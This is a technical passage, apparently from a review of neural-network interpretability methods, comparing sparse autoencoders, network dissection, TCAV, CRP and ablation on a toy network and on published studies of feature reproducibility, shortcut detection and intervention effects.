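A dictionary of 73,728 features is too large for people to name by hand. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what they have in common. A language model then tests the description in a separate run, and Heap and colleagues describe three such tests. In simulation, the model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it identifies which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and identifies whether those tokens activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation.

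In the interface built by Stevens and colleagues, a user selects part of a photograph, such as a bird's wing. The program adds up each feature's activations over that part and displays other images that strongly activate the features with the highest totals.

A name based on a feature's strongest examples gives little information about the inputs that should activate the feature but don't. To measure how often features activate on suitable inputs, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They repeated this for each feature. The share of new texts that activate the feature is called the "hit rate" here, because their term, "sensitivity", could be mistaken for a derivative. The method doesn't need a written description of the feature, which could be wrong.

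In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a naming score of at least 0.9. Most of these did well, but 82 had a hit rate of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a hit rate of 0.2 or less. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples, so the quality of the new texts did not cause the failures.

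Average hit rates were lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Absorption may partly explain this, because a larger dictionary has more room for specific features. The true rates could also be lower, since Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when their example texts were shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. So if a "watermark" feature is inactive on an image, an auditor can't conclude that the layer has not encoded a watermark.

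### Would another training run find the same features?

If SAEs discovered the features a network really has, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

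The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list every feature a network uses.

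The amount of disagreement depends on the SAEs' design and training. SAEs trained with the penalty on total activation were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of SAEs with this penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Different dictionaries can also lead to the same conclusion about the network. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained SAEs from ten sets of starting weights on an image classifier. The features varied, but suppressing the main feature for a class had a consistent effect on the classifier. We can't safely infer from a consistent effect that the features are reproducible. As the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states, functional behaviour does not guarantee this.

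### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with a dictionary size and number of active features that matched the artificial data.

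In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Each of the four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which arranges its features in a hierarchy, recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them very common. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

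TopK did well in the easier artificial test but gives inconsistent results on real language models. If it recovered the true features there as well as it did in the test, separate runs would agree. Unlike the artificial activations, real ones may not be sums of a fixed list of features, or the features may differ too much in how common they are.

The bias towards common features is particularly a problem when looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut may affect only a few images. Leaving out such a feature can add little squared error even when the feature strongly affects the output. For example, a dictionary without a text feature would reconstruct image D's activations of (3, 3, 1) as (3, 3, 0). This preserves 18 of the 19 units of squared activation, about 95%, but raises the animal score from 4 to 6.

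Loss recovered is a more relevant measure for language models. It compares how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace the activations with how much they worsen when the activations are set to zero. Using the reconstructions ablates everything the dictionary leaves out. A good result means the dictionary as a whole preserves most of what the network needs, but it doesn't show which features the network uses.

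### Random networks and random directions

Good naming scores can also be misleading. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Scores were much lower for a control, a trained model that received random noise in place of its normal representation of each token, and were near chance in the largest model.

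A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still passes on information about its input. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can easily name it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The naming scores did not reflect this difference between the dictionaries.

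The gap was larger in the smallest models, where the random copies had relatively low scores. In an earlier study of a one-layer transformer, naming scores also distinguished a trained network from a random one. SAEs trained on a chess-playing model captured much more meaningful structure than those trained on a random network, perhaps because important chess concepts, unlike words, are not already separate in the input.

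Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values and learned only when to use them. Another kept its encoder weights fixed and learned the decoder directions and activation thresholds. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they began. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs:

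| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Naming score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling for claims that the network relies on SAE features, because it comes from changing features and observing the model's behaviour. If partly random features pass that test, passing it is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

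However, the baselines were not wholly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, learned direction. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 allows substantial learning. The other two baselines each trained one half of the SAE. The experiment is better evidence against the tests than against the features. Korznikov and colleagues also use it this way, and they recommend the baselines as a minimum check for future SAEs.

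### SAE features compared with plain probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a more practical test. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn a new concept more easily than one that uses raw activations. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a text mentioned a living room. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

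The researchers chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. Choosing by test performance would have favoured the SAEs by giving them extra chances to win by luck. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average performance.

SAEs gave no average gain when training examples were scarce, when one label was much rarer than the other or when some labels were wrong. SAE probes often did worse than plain ones on altered test data, such as texts in another language. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in these difficult conditions.

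This is a poor result for SAEs as a tool for detecting known concepts, but it has less bearing on whether the network uses the features. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so they contain no information beyond what is available to a plain probe. Both kinds of probe measure only what the layer encodes.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody had thought to test. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of accidents. With network dissection or TCAV, someone would have had to think of "Brazil" and "accident" first.

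Stevens and colleagues looked for the same concepts in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The closest feature to Brazil responded to some of the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to images of lamps. They suggest that CLIP learned such concepts from the text that accompanied its training images. The comparison uses only a few examples, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that a feature missing from one dictionary might have appeared in another.

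Some researchers have responded to the probing results by recommending SAEs only for some uses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Kantamneni and colleagues are less sure that SAEs are needed for discovery. They used SAE features to find misleading patterns and labelling errors in their datasets, but obtained similar results with simpler methods afterwards.

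### Editing features in image models

Stevens and colleagues ablate features without losing the information that the SAE fails to rebuild. They compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, change the feature activations, decode them and add e back. If the edit sets feature j to zero, everything else cancels and the new activations are

x′ = x − z_j·d_j.

The edit therefore subtracts exactly what the feature had added. In a photograph of a blue jay, reducing a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a model that labels the parts of a scene, suppressing a sand feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and hardly affected the other areas. These are clear ablation effects, but Stevens and colleagues present them as individual examples and don't report how often such edits succeed.

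Flovik measured the effect on a whole test set. The network was a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten classes of photographs, and the SAE used its last layer before the classification. For each class, Flovik took the feature with the strongest average activation and weakened the final weights according to

w′_ij = w_ij·max(0, 1 − α·|c_j|),

where w_ij connects unit j to class i, c_j is the entry for unit j in the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength of the edit. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes.

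This edit weakens everything that passes through the affected units, including other concepts that share them. But Flovik also changed the activations along the same feature's direction without changing the weights, and accuracy again fell to almost zero. A more serious limitation is that the feature was chosen from the last layer of a network with only ten classes because it is strongest for churches, so it may represent little more than the answer "church".

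A more informative feature, "tower", responded to churches and to tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, probably because the network could also recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the feature seems to have counted against that class. The strength of its activation would not have predicted these differences.

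Sharma (2026) had much less success with single features in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The network distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and its SAE explained 99.8% of the variance in the last set of feature maps. Sharma picked eight easily interpreted features, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Sharma then blurred the area around each patch in one test and set the feature to zero everywhere in the image in another.

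| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same image | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The network relied on the parts of the image that the features marked, but very little on the features themselves. Blurring an area removes everything in it, including the information carried by other features, so it is not equivalent to removing a single feature. Still, a fall of 0.098 is very small. Even removing the feature with the largest effect, whose 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 747s, lowered the score by only 0.237.

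Sharma attributes this to the network spreading its evidence over many features, and suggests removing related features together. Eight hand-picked features from one SAE are not enough to establish how common this is, but the toy network shows how it could happen. With the three-feature dictionary, setting the fur feature to zero on image A leaves the score at 6, because the feature is already inactive there. Setting both the fur feature and the merged feature to zero lowers the score to 0.

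## Where do the methods agree and conflict on the same network?

The table lists each method's numbers for the toy network, with the ablation effect in the last row for comparison. The SAE is the two-feature dictionary learned from images A, B and C.

| Method | What the number measures | Fur | Grass | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | IoU of the matching unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SAE | Feature activation on image D | 3 | 3 | no feature |
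| TCAV | Share of animal images whose score rises along the CAV | 0.75 | 0.75 or 0 | 0 |
| CRP | Relevance (contribution) on image D | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Ablation | Change in the score of image D | −4 | 0 | +2 |

All four methods find fur, and ablation confirms that the network uses it. But they agree partly because fur has its own unit. Rotating the first two axes, as in the section on network dissection, leaves every output score of the network unchanged but replaces the fur and grass units with u and v. Unit u matches both fur and grass with an IoU of 0.8, and on image A it receives all 6 points of relevance. Someone who named it "grass" would conclude that grass produced the whole animal score. CAVs and SAE features would rotate with the activations and give the same results.

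The results for grass conflict for two reasons. Network dissection and the SAE measure what the layer encodes, while CRP measures contribution to the output, so an IoU of 1 and a relevance of 0 are both correct. The TCAV score of 0.75 is wrong because the CAV mixes grass with fur. Comparing the CAV with the labelled units would reveal the mixing, since its cosine similarity is 0.71 with both the fur unit and the grass unit. A clean grass CAV would have a similarity of 1 with the grass unit and 0 with the fur unit.

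Text is harder for the methods because it is rare in these images and lowers the score. The SAE has no feature for it because none of its training images contained text. TCAV gives 0 for both text and the clean grass CAV, but averaging the derivatives over the four animal images would give −1.5 for text and 0 for grass. CRP shows the effect of text on image D but not on image E.

### Four channels that respond to buttons

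In trained networks, units that respond to much the same thing can push a class score in opposite directions. Achtibat and colleagues found an example in features.40, a late layer of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They first grouped the layer's channels by how similarly they activate. For channels q and p, they took q's example images, computed the cosine similarity between the two channels' activation maps on each image and averaged the results. They repeated this with p's examples and averaged the two values:

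ρ_qp = ½(cos_qp + cos_pq).

One group contained channels whose examples showed typewriter keys, laptop keyboards, telephone buttons, dials and even roof shingles photographed at an angle. Four of these channels, 7, 94, 357 and 446, all responded to buttons or keys. They were active in partly the same places, whether the picture showed a remote control or a laptop. Their relevance was quite different:

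| Channel | Typical examples | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

Channel 446 was not useless, since it was highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

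A method that labels channels by activation would treat these four as near duplicates. If network dissection's list of concepts contains "button" but nothing more specific, channels that are active on the same buttons get the same name. A person might then merge them to simplify the analysis, a possibility Achtibat and colleagues set out to test.

Merging the round-button and keyboard channels into one "button" concept would hide their opposite effects on the remote-control score. Suppose the round-button channel has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 into that score, and the keyboard channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of −1. Their contributions are 3 and −2, but the merged concept would be credited with only 1. The score's derivative along a "button" CAV that pointed equally along both channels would be 0, so buttons would seem not to matter to the class. An SAE could also merge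 the two channels into one feature if they usually rose and fell together, as it merged fur and grass.

The methods disagree here because they describe the channels at different levels of detail. "Button" correctly describes all four, but the network distinguishes between kinds of button, and the relevance scores reflect this because CRP computes them separately for each class. The signs of the scores still show contributions only as LRP's rules define them, so ablating channel 357 on pictures of remote controls would be a useful check. The remote-control score should rise if the sign is right.

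### How closely does relevance follow activation?

Achtibat and colleagues compared activation with relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. Across the neurons of one channel, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of 0.111. For a single strongly activating neuron, the correlation across inputs was 0.547. A straight line would therefore explain about 1% of the variation in the first case and 30% in the second. These figures describe one channel and one neuron, so they show that the two measures can differ but not how much they differ in a typical network.

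The correlation between activation and relevance has a similar range in the toy network. Over its six images, it is 0.71 for fur and −0.05 for text. The text correlation is low because LRP has no score left to divide in the image with the strongest text. A unit with a large ablation effect can therefore have a low correlation.

The polysemantic VGG-16 channel that responds to cars and coarse patterns shows the difference between activation and relevance on real photographs. A photograph of an ambulance activated it most strongly, but the channel ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance on that image and received 0.8% of the total relevance (ignoring signs). On a picture of an alligator, it ranked second and received 5.1%. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both examples chosen by activation and examples chosen by relevance.

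### Planting a shortcut

When two methods disagree about an ordinary network, there is usually no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data, but they then have to check that the network learned it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. The three vision models tested, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to learn the link between bird type and background, so a method that found no shortcut in them might have been right. For this reason, the researchers dropped the measure from their evaluation.

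Delzer and Bender checked this before making any comparisons. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image datasets, four of which had two versions. Each of these versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images in both classes, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the shortcut and only 2% of the other did. The fifth dataset, photographs of ovarian follicles, already contained a natural shortcut, and they left it unchanged.

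In Squares, the simplest set, the network had to judge whether a small red square was bright or dark, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut. The network trained on the symmetric version scored 97.5% on validation images with the same bias. On a balanced test set, it scored 51.1% overall and only 1.8% in the worst of the four groups formed by class and background, because it had almost ignored the square.

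The study combined CRP with CAVs and did not use network dissection or SAEs. The researchers used CRP to compute relevance scores for the units of a hidden layer, and the clustering approach mentioned earlier, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), to label images by shortcut. They then computed a CAV for the shortcut from these labels and used it to correct the network.

### What the relevance clusters missed

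The next table shows how well the clusters matched the planted shortcuts. Each percentage is the share of correct labels in the worst cluster.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% | No usable labels |
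| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in breast tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | No usable labels | 64.5% |
| Follicles (one version) | Stage of growth | Size | 63.4% | – |

(The paper's text and tables disagree about which version of the Smiling data gave usable labels, but the group sizes in the tables fit the symmetric one.)

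For Smiling, the clustering put 30 images in a group that should have held ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. This is a surprisingly poor result, since watermarks had helped to make the approach well known. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced the approach with two classifiers trained on the same photographs. The clusters suggested that the older design, based on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of image patches), used a copyright watermark and that the deep network did not. Delzer and Bender's watermark was a much less distinct cue, because it was present in every picture and varied only in how visible it was. They also had very few exceptions from which a second cluster could form.

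*DORA* (2022) had already warned that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss artefacts without a consistent shape and position. Scoring hidden units instead of pixels should help with position, since a channel can respond to the same cue anywhere in the image, but it requires choosing a layer. A middle layer separated the Squares images better than the penultimate one, while the other datasets usually worked best in one of the last two layers. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably give better clusters. Some that looked convincing on the face photographs gave poor clusters, while worse-looking ones on Squares gave good clusters. Delzer and Bender suggest that clusters depend on relevance patterns being consistent within a group and different between groups.

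Relevance measures contribution to the prediction, so in two of the failures in the table, the clusters may have found accidental shortcuts that the networks used. In Camelyon17, the clusters picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture. All of these images happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar predicted the label. In the Blond data, the images often grouped by background colour, which also seemed to be linked to hair colour in the small sample. The scoring counts both as failures because neither was the planted shortcut, and there were no labels to check whether the networks used them.

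### Correcting the network along a CAV

In the second half of the study, Delzer and Bender tested whether the shortcut's CAV was good enough to correct the network. They computed each CAV from images of a single class so that it would not also capture the difference between the classes.

They used the CAV in two ways. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) replaces the part of the activations a that lies along the CAV v with the average for images without the shortcut:

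a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z),

where z is that average. In the toy network, with the text CAV (0, 0, 1) and images without text for the average, image E becomes (3, 3, 0) and its score rises from 0 to 6. Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and trains the network further, with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups for the datasets with usable clusters. Results labelled "true" used the correct shortcut labels, and those labelled "CRP" used the labels from the clusters.

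| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true | P-ClArC, CRP | RR-ClArC, true | RR-ClArC, CRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

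The two families worked together well on Squares, where relevance identified the right images and the CAV computed from them made the network much less dependent on the background. On Smiling, poor labels lowered RR-ClArC's score by nearly 12 points but P-ClArC's by only about 1. On Asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC slightly reduced accuracy even with the correct labels, so the clusters can't have caused this failure.

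Small differences in the table mean little. The validation sets had only two images in each of the rarest groups, which made it hard to choose the best settings. On symmetric Squares, the clusters' labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy differed by 7 points between the two sets of labels. The gains also reflect more than the effect of ablating the CAV, because the networks were trained further after P-ClArC's projection.

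Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which belongs to none of the four families, gave the most consistent correction. It creates altered images that change the network's answer, asks an expert whether the true class has changed too, and trains the network on the images for which the expert says no. It had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine cases, including both versions of Blond, and didn't need shortcut labels. But the expert was a second network trained on unbiased data, so the method had a reliable source of correct answers that the clusters lacked.

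### Other comparisons, and a missing one

Fong and Vedaldi compared single channels with learned combinations, and Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with plain probes. Each comparison covers two of the method families. Both examine what a network encodes, so neither can establish which method better shows what the network uses.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues came close to combining network dissection with CAVs by taking their concept images and object outlines from Broden, the dataset made for network dissection. The labels that network dissection uses as its list of concepts can therefore also be used to check CAV directions.

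Comparing what a network encodes with what it uses can also reveal possible shortcuts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a vision transformer relies on for a class although they rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. It measures reliance by the strength of the connections between features, and co-occurrence by how often the features are active on the same images. This method identified suspicious features for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human labels. Because the shortcuts were not planted in advance, the examples don't show how many the method misses.

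Activation alone is weaker evidence that a model uses a concept. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained an SAE on a layer of Grounding DINO, an object detector, and had people inspect the 64 examples that activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded strongly to detections that contained hands, which the paper describes as an apparent spurious correlation. The examples are good evidence that the layer encodes hands, but not that hands affect the detector's output.

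None of these studies runs all four methods on one trained network or scores them against the same planted shortcut. A fair comparison would be difficult to design, because network dissection and TCAV need the shortcut named in advance, which reveals most of what the test is meant to find, while CRP and SAEs need only a person who can recognise it in the results. Recognising it can still be hard. Delzer and Bender knew what they had planted, but they still had to tune the clustering extensively and mark most clusters by hand. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same labels.

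## Does a feature that accompanies a behaviour also change it?

People who audit a network usually want to act on what they find, for example by removing the feature behind a shortcut. They often choose features by observing which ones are active when the behaviour occurs. In photographs where animals usually stand on grass, the toy network's grass unit would usually be active when the animal score is high, but removing it would not change the score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, preprint, October 2026) studies this problem for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in language models. It proves that observation alone cannot in general rule out such mistakes, and tests how large they are in practice.

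### The first-order effect of an edit

An intervention changes a layer's activations H by some edit Δ(H). Steering adds a fixed multiple of a feature's decoder direction to every input's activations, while zeroing a feature subtracts whatever the feature had added. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where F is the output, ∇F is its gradient, E is the average over inputs and the dot is the entry-by-entry product, summed. The result is the change that the edit would cause if the gradient stayed the same throughout, which makes it a first-order estimate.

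On image D, the sensitivity to fur is 2 and the sensitivity to text is −2. Adding 0.5 to fur therefore has an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Zeroing fur has an attribution of −3 × 2 = −6, but its real effect is −4. Zeroing text has an attribution of −1 × −2 = 2, which matches its real effect.

One backward pass per input gives the gradient for every feature, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each feature. Earlier researchers used the same estimate as a quick substitute for ablation and called it attribution patching. Guo and colleagues treat it as the quantity that observational scores ought to predict.

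### What observation leaves open

Suppose an auditor has only images A, B and C and the blank image, and can record activations and scores but not gradients. None of these images contains text, so h3 is always 0. The formula

f = 2·ReLU(h1 − h3) + t·h3

therefore gives the same four scores for any value of t. Every correlation or probe coefficient that the auditor computes is also the same. But the sensitivity to text at image A is t − 2. If t is 0, this is the toy network and text lowers the score. If t is 2, a little text has no effect, and if t is 5, it raises the score.

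Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this example. If any part of the average edit lies outside the span of the differences between the observed activations, the observations are compatible with any value of the attribution, positive or negative. The same is true of the full change in the output, not just the first-order estimate.

The proposition is about what one can establish from activations and outputs alone. Its proof assumes that adding any linear function to F gives another possible network. Someone who knew more about the network could rule out some of these alternatives, and someone with access to its weights could compute the gradient.

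Observing the study's prompts could reveal very little about the effect of steering. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group they evaluated had at most 11 prompts, whose differences can span at most ten directions. For a typical feature, over 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside those directions. A high figure is expected because the layers had between 768 and 4,096 units at every token position, and ten directions can cover very little of such a space. More prompts would cover more of it. The proposition shows that correlations can lead to wrong predictions about an intervention, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

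### Three sources of error

To compare an observational score with an intervention, one first has to turn it into a predicted change. Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from the activations along a feature's direction. They multiply its slope by the average amount that the edit moves the activations in that direction. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ. Their Theorem 1 splits its distance from the attribution into three terms:

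ρ − α = s + c − e.

The first term, s, is the Stein residual, which arises when the output follows a curve. Images A and E differ only in text, which rises from 0 to 4 while the animal score falls from 6 to 0. A line through the two points has a slope of −1.5. The actual sensitivities are −2 on A and 0 on E, which average −1. For one unit of text added to both images, the probe-implied change is −1.5, the attribution is −1 and the residual is −0.5. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

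The omitted-variable term, c, arises when something else changes along with the feature in the data but not in the edit. Suppose two photographs have activations (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and score 6 and 2. Grass and fur rise together, so a probe that uses only grass has a slope of 2. Adding grass alone doesn't change the score, so the gap of 2 between the slope and the edit's effect comes entirely from fur. Filters and patterns for computing a concept activation vector can differ for a similar reason. In a language model, the omitted variable may be the same feature at another position in the text, because a probe often uses only the last token of a prompt while an ablation removes the feature at every position.

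The third term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a feature has an activation x of 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output is x²/4. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the probe's slope is 1/2. Zeroing the feature changes its activation by −1 on average, so the probe-implied change is −1/2. The edit and gradient are both 0 on the first prompt, but −2 and 1 on the second, so the attribution, which is their average product, is (0 − 2)/2 = −1. For steering, the covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt. For ablation it can be large, particularly for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

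In this last example, the probe's estimate of the ablation effect is correct. Zeroing the feature changes the two outputs by 0 and −1, an average of −1/2, and the attribution is twice as large. The theorem measures how far a probe is from the first-order effect, which can differ from the effect of an ablation. Tests with real interventions are therefore needed to justify using the attribution.

### Testing the predictions

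Guo and colleagues used one SAE at one layer of each of four models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They took the log-probability of the correct answer as the output and put it on a common scale within each task.

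They selected most of the features with flow-disentangled feature importance (FDFI), which ranks features by how well they help predict the output and allows for features that vary together. For a steering edit, the attribution of a typical selected feature was only 3–5% as large as the probe's slope, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain. In a related test on features with large slopes, the gap also appeared with a second SAE for each of the three models that had a suitable alternative.

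The researchers then tested both predictions by steering. For 380 combinations of feature and task, this time chosen for their large slopes, they moved the activations slightly in both directions along the feature. In all 380, the attribution had the right sign and was closer than the slope to the measured effect. This checks the calculation more than its usefulness, because a derivative should predict the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

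The attribution was less accurate for larger steps. When the step equalled the feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the features selected by FDFI, depending on the model. When the step was five times that size, this rose to 65–74%. Even then, the attribution was nearly always closer to the measured effect than the slope was.

The researchers also zeroed individual features and compared the real change in the output with two predictions, one from each prompt's gradient and one from the probe:

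| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient is clearly the better predictor of a feature's effect, but on the two Gemma models it predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. This matters to an auditor who wants to rank features by importance.

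Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, so its score of 17–35% doesn't mean that it usually pointed the wrong way. They later tried probes that averaged over all positions in a prompt, which almost eliminated these zeros. The new probes still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, and the attribution was typically only 6–30% as large as the change the probes implied. Reading only the last token therefore explains only part of the failure.

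### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for the language task. Zeroing its top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Predictions from the gradient were fairly close to both changes. On the study's standardised scale, the predicted change was 0.012 for the first feature, against an actual change of 0.015, and 0.224 for the 23rd, against 0.201.

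The 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Its rank could not have shown this, because FDFI measures importance without direction. But the example is favourable, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, and only from tasks on which selection by attribution had beaten FDFI. The same two features had much weaker effects on the other prompts shown. Zeroing the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for "Most people in Lebanon speak", and that of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for a question about Italy.

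### Choosing features by their predicted effect

In a broader comparison of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues counted how often the feature each score ranked first also had the strongest response to steering. With a moderate step of one standard deviation, the two matched in all 28 cases for the attribution, four for the FDFI statistic and two for the probe's slope. Random choice would match in about three. With a step the size of the maximum activation, the attribution matched in 16 cases, and with a step five times that size, it matched in only 5 of 28.

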